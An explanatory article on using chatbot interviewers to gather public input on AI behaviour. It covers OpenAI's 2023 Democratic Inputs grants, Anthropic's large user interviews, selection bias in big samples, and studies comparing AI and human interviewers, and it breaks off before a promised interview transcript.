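# Chatbot interviews used to gather public input on how AI systems should behave

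## What these interviews are and how they began

Since 2023, AI companies and research groups have used chatbots to ask members of the public how AI systems should behave, and have tried to turn the conversations into rules, rankings or training data. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) reproduces an exchange from one of the first trials. A participant was explaining what OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, should consider when someone asks it for advice about an abortion. The participant thought the person should find help from people who would give her the medical information she needs without pushing her towards abortion, adoption or keeping the pregnancy: "Your choice really is your choice". The chatbot conducting the trial replied that the participant seemed to value supporting others in decisions that reflect their own values. It then asked for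 a specific time when the participant had felt this way, saying that a personal story would help.

Here, a chatbot interviewer is a language model (the kind of program that runs ChatGPT) instructed to ask a person open questions and compose follow-up questions in response to what the person has just said. In the trial described in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team set up its chatbot to ask for personal stories and role models, but the chatbot took the value it asked about from what the participant had just typed.

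A fixed questionnaire has no follow-ups of this kind. In the World Values Survey, which the Meaning Alignment Institute gives as an example, 60,000 people around the world say whether they agree that "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith", but are never asked why. The institute suspects that people who answer differently often share reasons. That may be true, but answers to a fixed question are easier to count. Each chatbot interview is a different conversation, so somebody has to decide which ones express the same view.

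Human interviewers have always asked follow-up questions, so the main thing chatbots change is how much interviewer time this takes. A session in the abortion trial took 15 to 20 minutes, some of it spent on other tasks. A human interviewer who was present throughout would need at least 125 hours for five hundred sessions, while a chatbot can hold all of them on the same afternoon. The information lost in a typed conversation is harder to measure. When Moats and Ganguly ran a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, ChatGPT rewrote a grammar question to mention a local festival, and the teachers responded with a long pause and some chuckling. The two researchers could not tell whether the teachers found this charming or clumsy, and they doubt that a model summarising the transcript would catch the ambivalence. They also report that one of the teams in OpenAI's programme found language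 models too deferential to ask the tough follow-ups that a human moderator would.

The third comparison is with statement voting, in which participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Its best-known platform is Pol.is, which grew out of the Tahrir Square uprising and the Occupy movement. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, call it a "wiki-survey" because the people taking the survey also write it. The organisers start with seed statements that cover a range of opinions. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and can then submit their own for others to vote on. The organisers can see from the votes which statements nearly everyone accepts and which divide participants into camps. In the trial that Devine and colleagues ran, 144 people agreed and 106 disagreed with the statement that in very religious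 countries tools like ChatGPT should reflect those traditions in their answers.

A Pol.is vote shows how many people agree or disagree with statements that participants wrote, but not why. Some of the 106 who objected may have disliked religion in chatbots, while others may have thought that a country's majority should not speak for its minorities. A chatbot interviewer could ask them to explain their reasons in their own words, but the interviews alone wouldn't show how many other participants shared those reasons.

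### Where the public could come in

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but gives it no settled way to respond to a frightened teenager or a request for legal advice, so developers train it further. Two of the methods they use matter for public input.

In the first, the developer shows people two or more answers to the same request and asks which is better. It then trains a second model, usually called a reward model, to predict these ratings, and adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. A rating records which answer a person preferred but not why, so the reward model has to infer what the preferred answers have in common. Changing who does the rating is the obvious way to bring in the public, but it doesn't remove this limitation.

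The second method starts from a constitution, a written document of principles that developers use to train or judge a model's behaviour. OpenAI's counterpart is called the Model Spec. In the version Moats and Ganguly describe, a "teacher" model checks answers against the principles, and its judgments replace the human ratings used in the first method. They credit this training with remarkable success against well-documented harms such as explicit racist hate speech. They think it does less well where it is unclear whether an answer upholds a principle, or where two principles conflict. With this method, the public could help write the constitution. Interviews suit this better than they suit the first method, because they produce reasons in words, which is also what a constitution is made of. But a sentence that many people accept may not be enough to determine what a model should do in a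 particular case.

Some researchers prefer to start from specific cases. A team at the University of Washington argues that general guidelines alone cannot settle questions such as what "harmless" means when someone uses a chatbot for online therapy. The team proposes supplementing constitutions with a collection of concrete situations and agreed judgements about them, from which a model could reason as a court does from precedent.

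### OpenAI's call of May 2023

The main early push came from OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for proposals dated 25 May. OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. According to Moats and Ganguly, who draw on an article in *Time*, the idea came out of conversations between OpenAI and Pol.is. Public deliberation might make AI more participatory, and language models might in turn take over the slow work of moderating groups and summarizing what people say.

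OpenAI required each team to involve at least 500 people and asked for processes that could scale and run online. It acknowledged in the call that this might sacrifice some of the benefits of meeting in person. Moats and Ganguly point out that the call even illustrated a hypothetical system, modelled on Pol.is, in which participants vote on statements while a chatbot coaches them to clarify their positions. This example made clear to applicants what sort of proposal OpenAI had in mind.

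One reason to seek scale is that citizens' juries and similar small bodies can hold high-quality discussions but sacrifice reach and representativeness, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes. Referendums and public consultations reach many people but gather little from each. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe a three-way tension between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality. A citizens' assembly can also take months to arrange and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. Their online process, which OpenAI funded, took two weeks and cost about $10,000 per topic, with more than 1,500 participants.

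Applicants could write their own policy question or choose from a list, which included how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes, when, if ever, it may give medical, financial or legal advice, and whom an image generator should draw when the request says only "a CEO". OpenAI confined the grants to questions about model behaviour because it could test them, by comparing an ordinary model with one modified to follow the public's recommendation. It also said that the results would not bind its decisions, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than better methods of getting them. Applications closed on 24 June, and OpenAI planned to name the winners on 14 July, which left only fourteen weeks before public reports were due on 20 October. It therefore makes sense to read the projects as tests of procedure, and as weak evidence of what any public wants from AI.

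OpenAI's own account, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance found far more than ten qualified teams and chose ten that would cover different backgrounds and approaches. The teams' members came from 12 countries and from fields including peace-building, journalism and machine learning. Because the committee was looking for variety, the mix of methods among the winners is weak evidence of what most applicants proposed.

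### The ten projects

The programme paid for less chatbot interviewing than its reputation suggests. OpenAI reports that AI played a useful role in nearly all the projects, but it counts speech transcription and data synthesis as well as customised chat interfaces. The table separates questioning people one at a time from moderating a group or summarising what people wrote. The last column gives the source for each entry, which is the team's own account where possible and otherwise Moats and Ganguly's review or the public repository in which OpenAI (2023) describes the projects. For Generative Social Choice, the source is the team's talk at a demonstration day in September 2023, which is preserved in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023).

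| Project and team | What the team tried | What the language model did | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning (Meaning Alignment Institute) | Asked 500 Americans which values ChatGPT should use, and linked the values in a "moral graph" showing which ones participants thought wiser | **Questioned people** one at a time | Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Deliberation at Scale (Common Ground, now Dembrane) | Put three or four people together on a video call to settle on principles | **Moderated** the calls | Moats and Ganguly |
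| Inclusive.AI (University of Illinois) | Compared voting methods among people with disabilities in the US and people from the Global South | **Moderated** group discussions | Moats and Ganguly |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable (Rappler) | Combined online focus groups with in-person ones under human moderators | **Moderated** the online groups | Moats and Ganguly |
| Collective Dialogues (Remesh) | Had people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers, then wrote a policy from the points of agreement | **Summarised** answers and drafted clauses | Konya and colleagues |
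| Recursive Public (vTaiwan and Chatham House) | Ran Pol.is votes with about 1,000 people and took the contentious topics into a second round | **Summarised** and grouped statements | Devine and colleagues |
| Generative Social Choice (Harvard) | Reduced many opinions to a slate, a few statements that together represent the range of views | **Summarised**, by writing statements a group could share | OpenAI's demonstration day |
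| Case Law for AI Policy (University of Washington) | Asked legal experts what makes an answer appropriate in concrete cases | **Neither**; it wrote variants of the cases | University of Washington |
| Aligned (Energize AI) | Developed guidelines with large-scale participation and an algorithm in the style of Twitter's Community Notes | **Neither**, as far as the description goes | OpenAI's repository |
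| Ubuntu-AI (University of Michigan) | Built a platform to credit and pay African artists whose work trains an image generator | **Neither** | Moats and Ganguly |

By this count, only one team in ten held chatbot interviews in the strict sense. The count leaves out focus groups moderated by a chatbot because participants hear one another, and one person's remark can change another's mind before the chatbot has said anything. That makes it difficult to treat a group discussion as a set of simultaneous interviews. One could still dispute the exclusion, since a chatbot moderating a group also asks questions and may well follow up on the answers.

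In the projects that used AI to summarise, people ran any conversations that took place. In the Remesh process, a human moderator could depart from the planned questions when something unexpected came up. Afterwards, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, condensed the responses that had won agreement across demographic groups and turned them into draft policy clauses. The facilitators picked the clauses for the first draft by hand. Devine and colleagues mention that a larger process might use AI facilitation, but they did not try it.

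The University of Washington project shows that a language model can be useful in public consultation by rewriting cases, even if it doesn't talk to the public or summarize their views. The researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. One case concerned a guest who will not leave an apartment, has hit his host and owes him money. The experts named the details that would change what a chatbot should say, such as the state the user lives in and the possibility of criminal assault. A model then rewrote the case with those details changed, which would have taken human writers a long time. Some of the new cases were thought-provoking, but the team concedes that others were merely confusing.

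Most of the ten used voting. Moats and Ganguly describe almost all of them as variations on Pol.is and attribute the similarity to the wording of the call. Interviews were unusual, but their use later grew the most. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, went on to interview about 81,000 of its users this way. The order of work has changed less since 2023 than the models have. Today's models are more capable, so the earlier models' failings as interviewers are poor evidence of what chatbots can do now.

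*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides the work of aligning AI to human values into three parts: drawing values out of people, reconciling them in an alignment target (a data structure that can be turned into an objective for training a model), and training the model. For interviews, it helps to divide the process further, because much can go wrong before the values are reconciled. The organisers first recruit participants, and people who don't take part have no say. The chatbot then interviews the participants. A model, or less often a person, records what each participant meant as a written value or statement, which the participant may or may not be able to correct. The organisers combine or summarise these records. Finally, the developer turns the result into rules that a model follows. In 2023, OpenAI alone decided whether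 to take that last step.

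## Who takes part and whom they represent

Organisers of these interviews have recruited a sample from a paid panel, invited everyone who uses a product, or sought out particular groups.

The 500 Americans in the moral-graph trial came from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys for money. Klingefjord and colleagues call them a representative sample because the team matched them to the country on age, sex and political party. Quotas like these set how many people over 60 take part, but those people still chose to join a panel and accept this task, so they may be more at ease with computers than most people their age.

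For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited anyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct the conversation. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. About 38,000 of them lived in North America or Western Europe, while about 5,000 lived in South Asia, which has roughly a quarter of the world's population. Anthropic warns that the participants were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. This kind of invitation can also miss people who use Claude only through an employer, because as of April 2026 Anthropic offered the interviewer on its free and paid personal plans but not on its commercial products.

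The third way is to identify the people the other two miss and seek them out. Inclusive.AI did this with disabled Americans and people in the Global South, Rappler with Filipinos, and Ubuntu-AI with African artists.

### Why 80,508 answers may be worth 32

Even a random sample usually differs a little from the population by chance. This difference is called sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If half of a population holds some opinion, about 95% of random samples of 500 people will give a result within about 4.4 percentage points of the true 50%. With samples of 80,508 people, the margin is about 0.35 points.

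Both figures assume that the organisers drew people at random, which neither the Meaning Alignment Institute nor Anthropic did. Selection bias arises when those who take part differ from those who don't, and a larger sample does nothing to remove it. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in any sample average is the product of three terms:

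error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, σ measures how much opinions vary (at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no opinion), and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between answering and holding the opinion. If people who hold the opinion are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the sample overstates how common the opinion is.

It follows how large a random sample would be equally accurate. The average squared error of a random sample of n people from a large population is σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's expression gives the effective sample size:

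n_eff = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

In an invented example, 80,508 people answer out of a population of 100 million, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is about 0.0008 and n_eff is about 32. A random sample of 32 people has a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.005 between holding an opinion and answering is about 50 times the 0.0001 that random selection from 100 million people would typically produce. If half the population holds the opinion, 0.005 means that about 9.5 in every 10,000 people who hold it answer, against about 6.6 in every 10,000 who don't. Support in the sample is then 58.8% instead of 50%. If the organisers double the number of invitations and the two groups go on answering in the same proportions, the result will still be 58.8%, but with a smaller margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

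His own example was the 2016 American presidential election. From a survey of voters, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and saying one would vote for Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) showed that, during the pandemic, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10. A much smaller survey tracked the official vaccination count well. But careful design doesn't always make a survey accurate. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) estimated that, in India, a weekly survey of 25,000 people had an effective sample size of 2, and a better-designed survey of 2,700 had an effective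 sample size of only 9.

These researchers could calculate ρ because they had an official count of votes or vaccinations to compare with. There is no official count of what people think ChatGPT should say about abortion, so nobody can calculate the effective size of the samples in these projects. A quota sample of 500 with the same imbalance between those who answer and those who don't would also be off by 8.8 points on average, so being small doesn't make it safer. Any advantage must come from the quotas, and perhaps from the payment, which gives people with no interest in AI a reason to take part.

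The formula applies to averages, however, and a large sample does help an interviewer who may only want to know what views exist. If one Claude user in a thousand held some view, and holding it did not affect whether users accepted the invitation, about 80 of the 80,508 participants would hold it. A random sample of 500 users would more likely than not include nobody who did.

### Claude's users and the American public

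Some direct evidence links willingness to take part with opinions about AI. OpenAI reports that some of its grant teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism correlated with greater support for how AI models behave in general, which was the subject the teams were asking about.

For the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most US states, with quotas in each for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. The published percentages are weighted to match the national population, so an Alaskan's answers count for less than a Californian's. Anthropic reports a national margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±0.43, and the difference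 presumably comes from the weighting. Neither figure accounts for selection bias. The survey also reached only people who use the internet, and weighting cannot supply the views of those who don't.

The survey included people who don't use AI, so its results show how a sample of users alone could mislead. Among all respondents, 64% worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 54% of those who use AI at work every day and 70% of those who don't use it at all. A survey of the daily users alone would therefore have underestimated this concern by 10 points, about the typical error of a random sample of two dozen people.

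On some other questions, surveying only AI users would have given nearly the same result as surveying the public. Anthropic looked separately at the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home. They are disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and they worry less than the public about every harm the survey listed. But 74% of them think the government should be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. So it makes little sense to call a sample of users good or bad in general. Meng similarly thinks data quality can be judged only for a particular question.

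Anthropic could not have got a national figure for trust in AI companies by interviewing only its Claude users. Only 15% of survey respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is built and what it is used for, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The heaviest users were more trusting of AI companies, and people who distrust those companies are presumably less likely to open an account with one, let alone spend time talking to its interviewer.

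Anthropic learned less from the survey about people's reasons. Respondents chose their hopes from a list of 17 and rated 20 possible harms. Anthropic has several possible explanations for why daily users worry less about jobs. For example, experience may help people adapt or show them what AI can't do, but the survey doesn't show which explanation is right. A chatbot interviewer could ask people why, but it would also have to interview non-users, whom the December interviews left out. Both studies dealt mainly with what people hope and fear from AI in general. Of the three samples, only the 500 Americans discussed how a chatbot should respond to particular requests.

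### Who refuses and who leaves

Even a well-chosen sample is of little use if many people in it won't talk to a machine. This was a concern with older automated systems, which followed a fixed script. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites a study from 2000 in which 24% of people broke off an automated telephone survey, compared with 2% when a human asked the questions.

Language models seem to do better at keeping participants, at least in writing. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a text chatbot added follow-up questions to an online survey. Slightly more people left after its first request for more detail than in the standard version, but far fewer than in earlier studies that pressed people to expand on open answers. Those who stayed rated the experience only slightly lower than people who took the standard version. These ratings are a little too favorable, since the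 people who disliked the chatbot most had probably left.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak to an AI interviewer, to type, or to choose between the two. Dropout was concentrated among those who had to speak, probably because of technical trouble and the extra effort. Voice interviews may therefore do less than hoped to bring in people who find typing difficult, although letting participants choose the format may prevent much of the dropout.

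The bias from dropout depends on what the people who left would have said, so it can't be worked out from the dropout rate alone. Suppose 100 people start an interview, 20 leave, and 48 of the remaining 80 favour some rule. The organisers would report 60% support, but support among all 100 could be anything from 48% to 68%.

Such experiments also begin with people who have agreed to take part in research, so they can't count those who would refuse a chatbot from the start. A review, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), finds the early signs encouraging, citing a study in which most people were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human, particularly about sensitive topics. But it treats the effect of hostility towards AI as an open question. Moats and Ganguly suspect that sceptics are less willing to take part and may need human moderators. They cite OpenAI's summary of the grants,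 which doesn't quite support this, because it mentions participants who were nervous about having AI write policy but still took part. I still expect hostility to make a difference, but nobody in the programme seems to have measured it.

### Going to the people panels miss

Most of the grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access. According to OpenAI, most of the recruitment platforms they consulted had too little reach or were unavailable.

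Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, did much of its recruiting in person. At its Social Good Summit in September 2023, Rappler (2023) launched a chat room called aiDialogue. ChatGPT, as the moderator "Rai", asked a focus group questions, followed up on the answers, summarised the discussion and suggested policies. People at the summit could join, and the Daily Guardian's *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm* reported that Rappler would offer access at its roadshows and other in-person events. Rappler also took sign-ups online for sessions of about 90 minutes.

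Typing in a chat room for ninety minutes requires a decent internet connection and some confidence at a keyboard. Rappler therefore also held focus groups, online and in person, in which people spoke to a human moderator. It wanted to include people with little access to technology or little experience using it, and to see whether participants expressed themselves differently in speech and in writing. It kept the groups small and put people of similar backgrounds together, which made it easier to trace a policy idea back to what someone had said.

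By 19 October the team had held 15 consultations on aiDialogue, four of which combined human and AI moderation, and had gathered 95 initial policy ideas. Participants recognised that the chatbot would scale better, but more of them found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy. The team also found language models poor at writing enforceable policies and concluded that experts would have to help.

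The more serious problem was with the transcripts of the spoken sessions, which the team made with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software. Rappler found that some of the errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said. Rappler had offered speech partly to include people who would struggle with a chat room, so the software was least reliable for some of the people the team had tried hardest to reach, who counted as participants even though their views may have been recorded wrongly. Speech recognition has improved since 2023 and may now handle these languages better, but an organiser would still need someone who speaks them to check the transcripts against the recordings.

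Rappler later put Rai into its own app. DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* describes how AI there flags breaches of the community's rules and human moderators decide what to do about them.

Ubuntu-AI approached African artists and designers as suppliers of work that AI companies want. *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023) describes a "double bind" in which artists who refuse to let AI companies use their work become invisible in what AI produces, while those who agree give it away. When the team asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about African art, nearly all of them concerned Africa's importance to Europe, such as when African art began to influence Picasso.

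On the team's platform, contributors upload pictures of their work, explain how and why they made it, and suggest questions to which it would be a good answer. An AI company that wants the collection has to pay into a fund for the contributors. The team started the fund with $40,000 of its OpenAI grant and planned to give $1,000 to one artist, chosen by lottery, each week for 40 weeks. Equal shares would have been too small to be worth sending. With 40,000 contributors, for example, each would get a dollar. But under the lottery most people receive nothing. With 1,000 contributors, at most 40 could win. Artists could also benefit in other ways, because the platform links to places where they sell their work and lets viewers ask about licensing it.

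Nayebare and colleagues found contributors through African non-governmental organisations, including artists' associations, textile guilds and groups that work with women crafters. These organisations decide who is a genuine artist and send out the invitations, because the team could not have checked thousands of individuals itself. This approach reaches people a survey panel would miss, but it leaves out artists who belong to no association. The project has since extended its work to artisans in Detroit, according to the University of Michigan's *Ubuntu-AI*.

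### A cross-section of the public, or the people most affected?

OpenAI's call for proposals defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides. Moats and Ganguly question whether the group must be statistically representative. They would also accept people who speak for particular communities or groups of users and have a stake in the outcome. They suspect organisers prefer representative samples partly because working with existing communities looks costly and messy.

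The case for seeking out particular groups is strongest when those groups are small. If 1% of the population has some disability, a perfectly representative sample of 500 will contain about five people who have it, too few to affect the result of most votes. People who would use a system in their work may also notice problems that nobody else has thought of. When Moats and Ganguly met teachers in Kolkata, they expected complaints about Western stereotypes, but one teacher worried that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes for schools across the country, students would learn to predict the questions. The researchers found these teachers through personal contacts, so the example can't show how common the worry is, but a concern can be worth knowing about even before anyone has measured how many people share it.

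Somebody has to decide who is affected. On abortion advice, women who have had abortions, doctors and religious groups could all claim a place, and a company free to choose among them could choose those likely to agree with it. Sampling the whole public avoids that choice, and avoiding it matters most when the resulting rule will apply to everyone. An organised group would also find it much harder to dominate a sample whose members the organisers pick than a consultation open to anyone. Rappler warns that online mobs and disinformation networks have taken over civic spaces before.

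Sampling methods can resolve part of this disagreement. An organiser can recruit far more people from a small group than its share of the population would warrant, study their answers separately, and give each of them less weight in the national total. Anthropic's survey did this for small states, and an interview project could do the same for wheelchair users or speakers of Hiligaynon. Klingefjord and colleagues instead propose interviewing a cross-section of people and letting participants judge whose values are wisest, without naming the experts in advance.

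Moats and Ganguly also want affected communities to have some control over the system, which neither approach gives them. They credit Ubuntu-AI as the only team that tried to work out how a community could own part of what an AI model produces and hold the model's makers to account. But in September 2023, contributors to Ubuntu-AI's platform could do little more than comment on one another's work. Nayebare and colleagues called the democratic side of the platform "relatively shallow" so far and hoped to hand over its ownership and governance later.

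## How the chatbot conducts the interview and how far it steers the answers

Researchers instruct a chatbot interviewer in ordinary language. For the GPT-4o interviewer in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), a polling expert designed the interview around three research questions, which the team turned into a guide instructing the chatbot to ask open, non-leading questions. After each reply, the software sent the model the whole guide and the conversation so far, and the model wrote the next message. The researchers therefore controlled the instructions but not the exact wording participants read.

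An interview guide also has to specify which questions everyone gets, when the chatbot should follow up, when it should stop, and whether participants approve the result. Projects have made very different choices.

### From the first question to the last

Participants in the moral-graph interviews first chose one of three requests to ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The interviewer, a chatbot running on GPT-4, then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and had no fixed questions after that. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice. People usually offer goals, rules or slogans instead, so the team gave the chatbot four strategies for finding out what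 they pay attention to.

The chatbot usually starts by asking about similar choices and what the participant pays attention to when acting on the value in question. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible. If they can't answer, it may ask about their personal history, such as a time when they lived by that value. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about a role model and what that person would pay attention to.

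Questions about real events are easier to answer than abstract ones, and people who are repeating a campaign slogan may have no story of their own to support it. But these strategies are based on the assumption that a person's view of how ChatGPT should behave comes from their own choices. Someone may have a considered view on abortion advice without ever having faced such a decision. Asking about their own life could produce a different view from the one they came with.

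The chatbot keeps asking questions until it can confidently state the value in the team's format. The team also instructs it to check that the considerations are more than practical. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may care whether it is open and whether it is intimate, but only the second reveals anything about their values. A second prompt is then used to generate a values card, a short record of the value, and the participant can ask for changes until satisfied. In the trial, 97% of participants got a card. Since producing a card was the chatbot's task, this figure is better evidence of GPT-4's ability to fill in the format than of the cards' accuracy.

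Anthropic built its interviewer around a fixed list of questions. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, researchers set the goals, Claude drafts a guide, and the researchers edit it. In the first test, on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) also put hypotheses about each group of participants into the instructions. With these in its prompt, the model may ask more follow-up questions about answers that fit the researchers' expectations.

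One participant in the December 2025 study published a copy of the conversation in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The chatbot asked what the blogger had last used an AI chatbot for, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, when AI had come close to that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against that vision. It wrote its own follow-up questions in between and said when the interview was halfway through. Near the end, it offered to stop or go deeper into an earlier answer, then asked if the blogger had anything to add. It summarized the blogger's views twice but never asked whether the summaries were right.

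Fixed questions make answers easier to count. Anthropic could report that 18.8% of participants mainly wanted "professional excellence" and 11.1% mainly wanted more free time because the interviewer had asked all of them the magic-wand question. Two participants in the moral-graph trial might get different second questions, but each could object to the card. An interviewer could both ask a fixed list of questions and give participants a record to approve.

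The follow-ups affected Anthropic's counts, however. Many participants began by talking about productivity, then named something else when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. For example, a wish to automate e-mails became a wish to spend more time with family. Anthropic treats the second answer as the real one, and it may be, but asking people what lies behind a wish to work faster leaves them little room to repeat that they want to work faster. The moral-graph question about the good behind a rule also relies on the assumption that the deeper answer is the real one. If Anthropic had classified people by their first answers, professional excellence would presumably have had a bigger lead, and it isn't obvious which ranking a developer should use.

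The list also put hopes before concerns, and asked for concerns that ran contrary to the hope. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led people to dwell on tensions between the two. It argues that the order can't explain everything, because an effect of the interview's structure should have been roughly uniform, whereas the link between raising a benefit and raising the matching harm varied across topics, from 1.6 to 3 times what one would expect by chance. But the same question can have a stronger effect on one topic than on another. Someone hoping for emotional support from AI will readily think of dependence when asked what could go wrong with that hope, while someone hoping to start a business has less reason to think of being laid off.

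Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues wanted tighter control over the model. Their platform, described in *AInterviewer* (2026), can ask the main questions exactly as the researchers wrote them, while a language model writes the follow-ups. It uses separate prompts to check whether the participant has already answered a question or refuses to answer it, and whether the chatbot has followed up enough. If the participant refuses, the interview moves on.

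Voice interviewers also seem able to keep to a script, though a script can't help with follow-up questions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* describes a voice interviewer that administered a 123-question survey in about 30 minutes, and none of the three voice studies it reviews reported an interviewer inventing questions or asking them out of order.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) observes that most research on AI interviewers evaluates the answers they obtain and pays less attention to how they behave. The most direct comparison with human interviewers, *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), has the same emphasis. It randomly assigned university students to a text interview with a chatbot or a person about times when they had needed help with their studies. All the interviews used the same guide and chat window, and students knew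 which kind of interviewer they had. The chatbot ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to host themselves. The two human interviewers were trained but not experts.

| Outcome | Chatbot (20 interviews) | Human (21 interviews) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 31 | 14 | below 0.001 |
| Characters typed per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 | 0.011 |
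| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 | 0.41 |
| Median length in minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 | 0.77 |
| Seconds to compose a question | 3 | 39 | below 0.001 |
| Specificity of answers (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of answers (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.77 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 | 0 | 0.021 (uncorrected) |

The chatbot drew about 65% more text per interview because it asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time. It tended to keep probing for as long as the guide allowed, and 7 of the 20 interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions. With a lower maximum, the same model would have drawn less text.

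Human interviewers got answers that were 34% longer per question than the chatbot did. Guven and colleagues compared nine outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one difference is a fluke. After they corrected for this, the difference in length was not statistically significant. Their figures imply a p-value of about 0.10 before correction, so the difference would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05 anyway. But an experiment with 41 participants can easily miss a real difference of this size. It could also have missed a difference in specificity, which two coders rated on a five-point scale without being told who had conducted the interview. The results rule out a human advantage of more than about 0.7 points, but half a point remains possible.

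The comparison excludes the chatbot's first and worst day, when it repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages unrelated to the subject. The team discarded all four chatbot interviews from that day and revised the system, but kept the four conducted by humans. This is reasonable for comparing working systems, but the early failures matter to an organiser planning thousands of interviews.

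More text gives an analyst more to work with and a participant more chances to mention something important, but the extra material isn't necessarily good. People may write more because a question interested them, or because the chatbot missed the point and they had to explain it again. A brief reply can be the most important one. Relevance ratings have a different weakness for gathering public input. The coders judged whether a reply addressed the question, so a reply that simply agrees with a leading question would count as fully relevant.

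Five participants used the skip button 22 times in total, all with the chatbot. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, that participants may have treated the interview more like a survey, or that the repeated probing may have worn them out. If refusing a machine is less awkward, that would be an advantage when the subject is abortion, because someone who would rather not answer can skip the question instead of making something up.

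Gårdhus and colleagues report earlier figures from this same experiment, so their results don't independently confirm it. The results also may not apply to experts talking face to face. Typing removes tone of voice and much of the chance to build trust, and the guide left out the usual friendly introduction, which probably hurt the human interviewers more than the chatbot.

There is less evidence on this point for spoken interviews. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 submissions from people in Brazil who spoke to a customised version of ChatGPT about their work for 10 to 15 minutes. Most participants found the questions clear (63) and would take part again (59). But 19 complained that the questions were generic, 19 that the chatbot took too little account of their answers, and 18 that the interview lacked depth.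 When asked which kind of interviewer they preferred, 25 leaned towards a human, 13 leaned towards an AI, and 28 chose the middle. The study had no comparison group interviewed by humans, and its figures leave out people who gave up. Participants submitted a summary written by the chatbot instead of the full conversation, so the researchers could not check whether its questions had been leading.

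Participants' satisfaction also doesn't show how far the chatbot steered their answers. After the 1,250 interviews with professionals, Anthropic found that 97% of participants rated the conversation 5 or higher out of 7 for how well it captured their thoughts. They gave these ratings just after the chatbot had repeated their thoughts back to them, often with compliments, and without seeing how an analyst would interpret the conversation.

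A person could also stay in charge of the follow-up questions. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), GPT-4o proposed one to three questions after each answer, and a human co-interviewer decided whether and when to ask one. The co-interviewer can reject a leading question before the interviewee hears it, but this arrangement brings back most of the labour that chatbots were supposed to save.

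### One interview, turn by turn

Klingefjord and colleagues published a complete conversation from the abortion scenario. They chose the one in which a model had rated the participant's first message the most ideological for that scenario, so it is a hard case for the interviewer and may not be typical.

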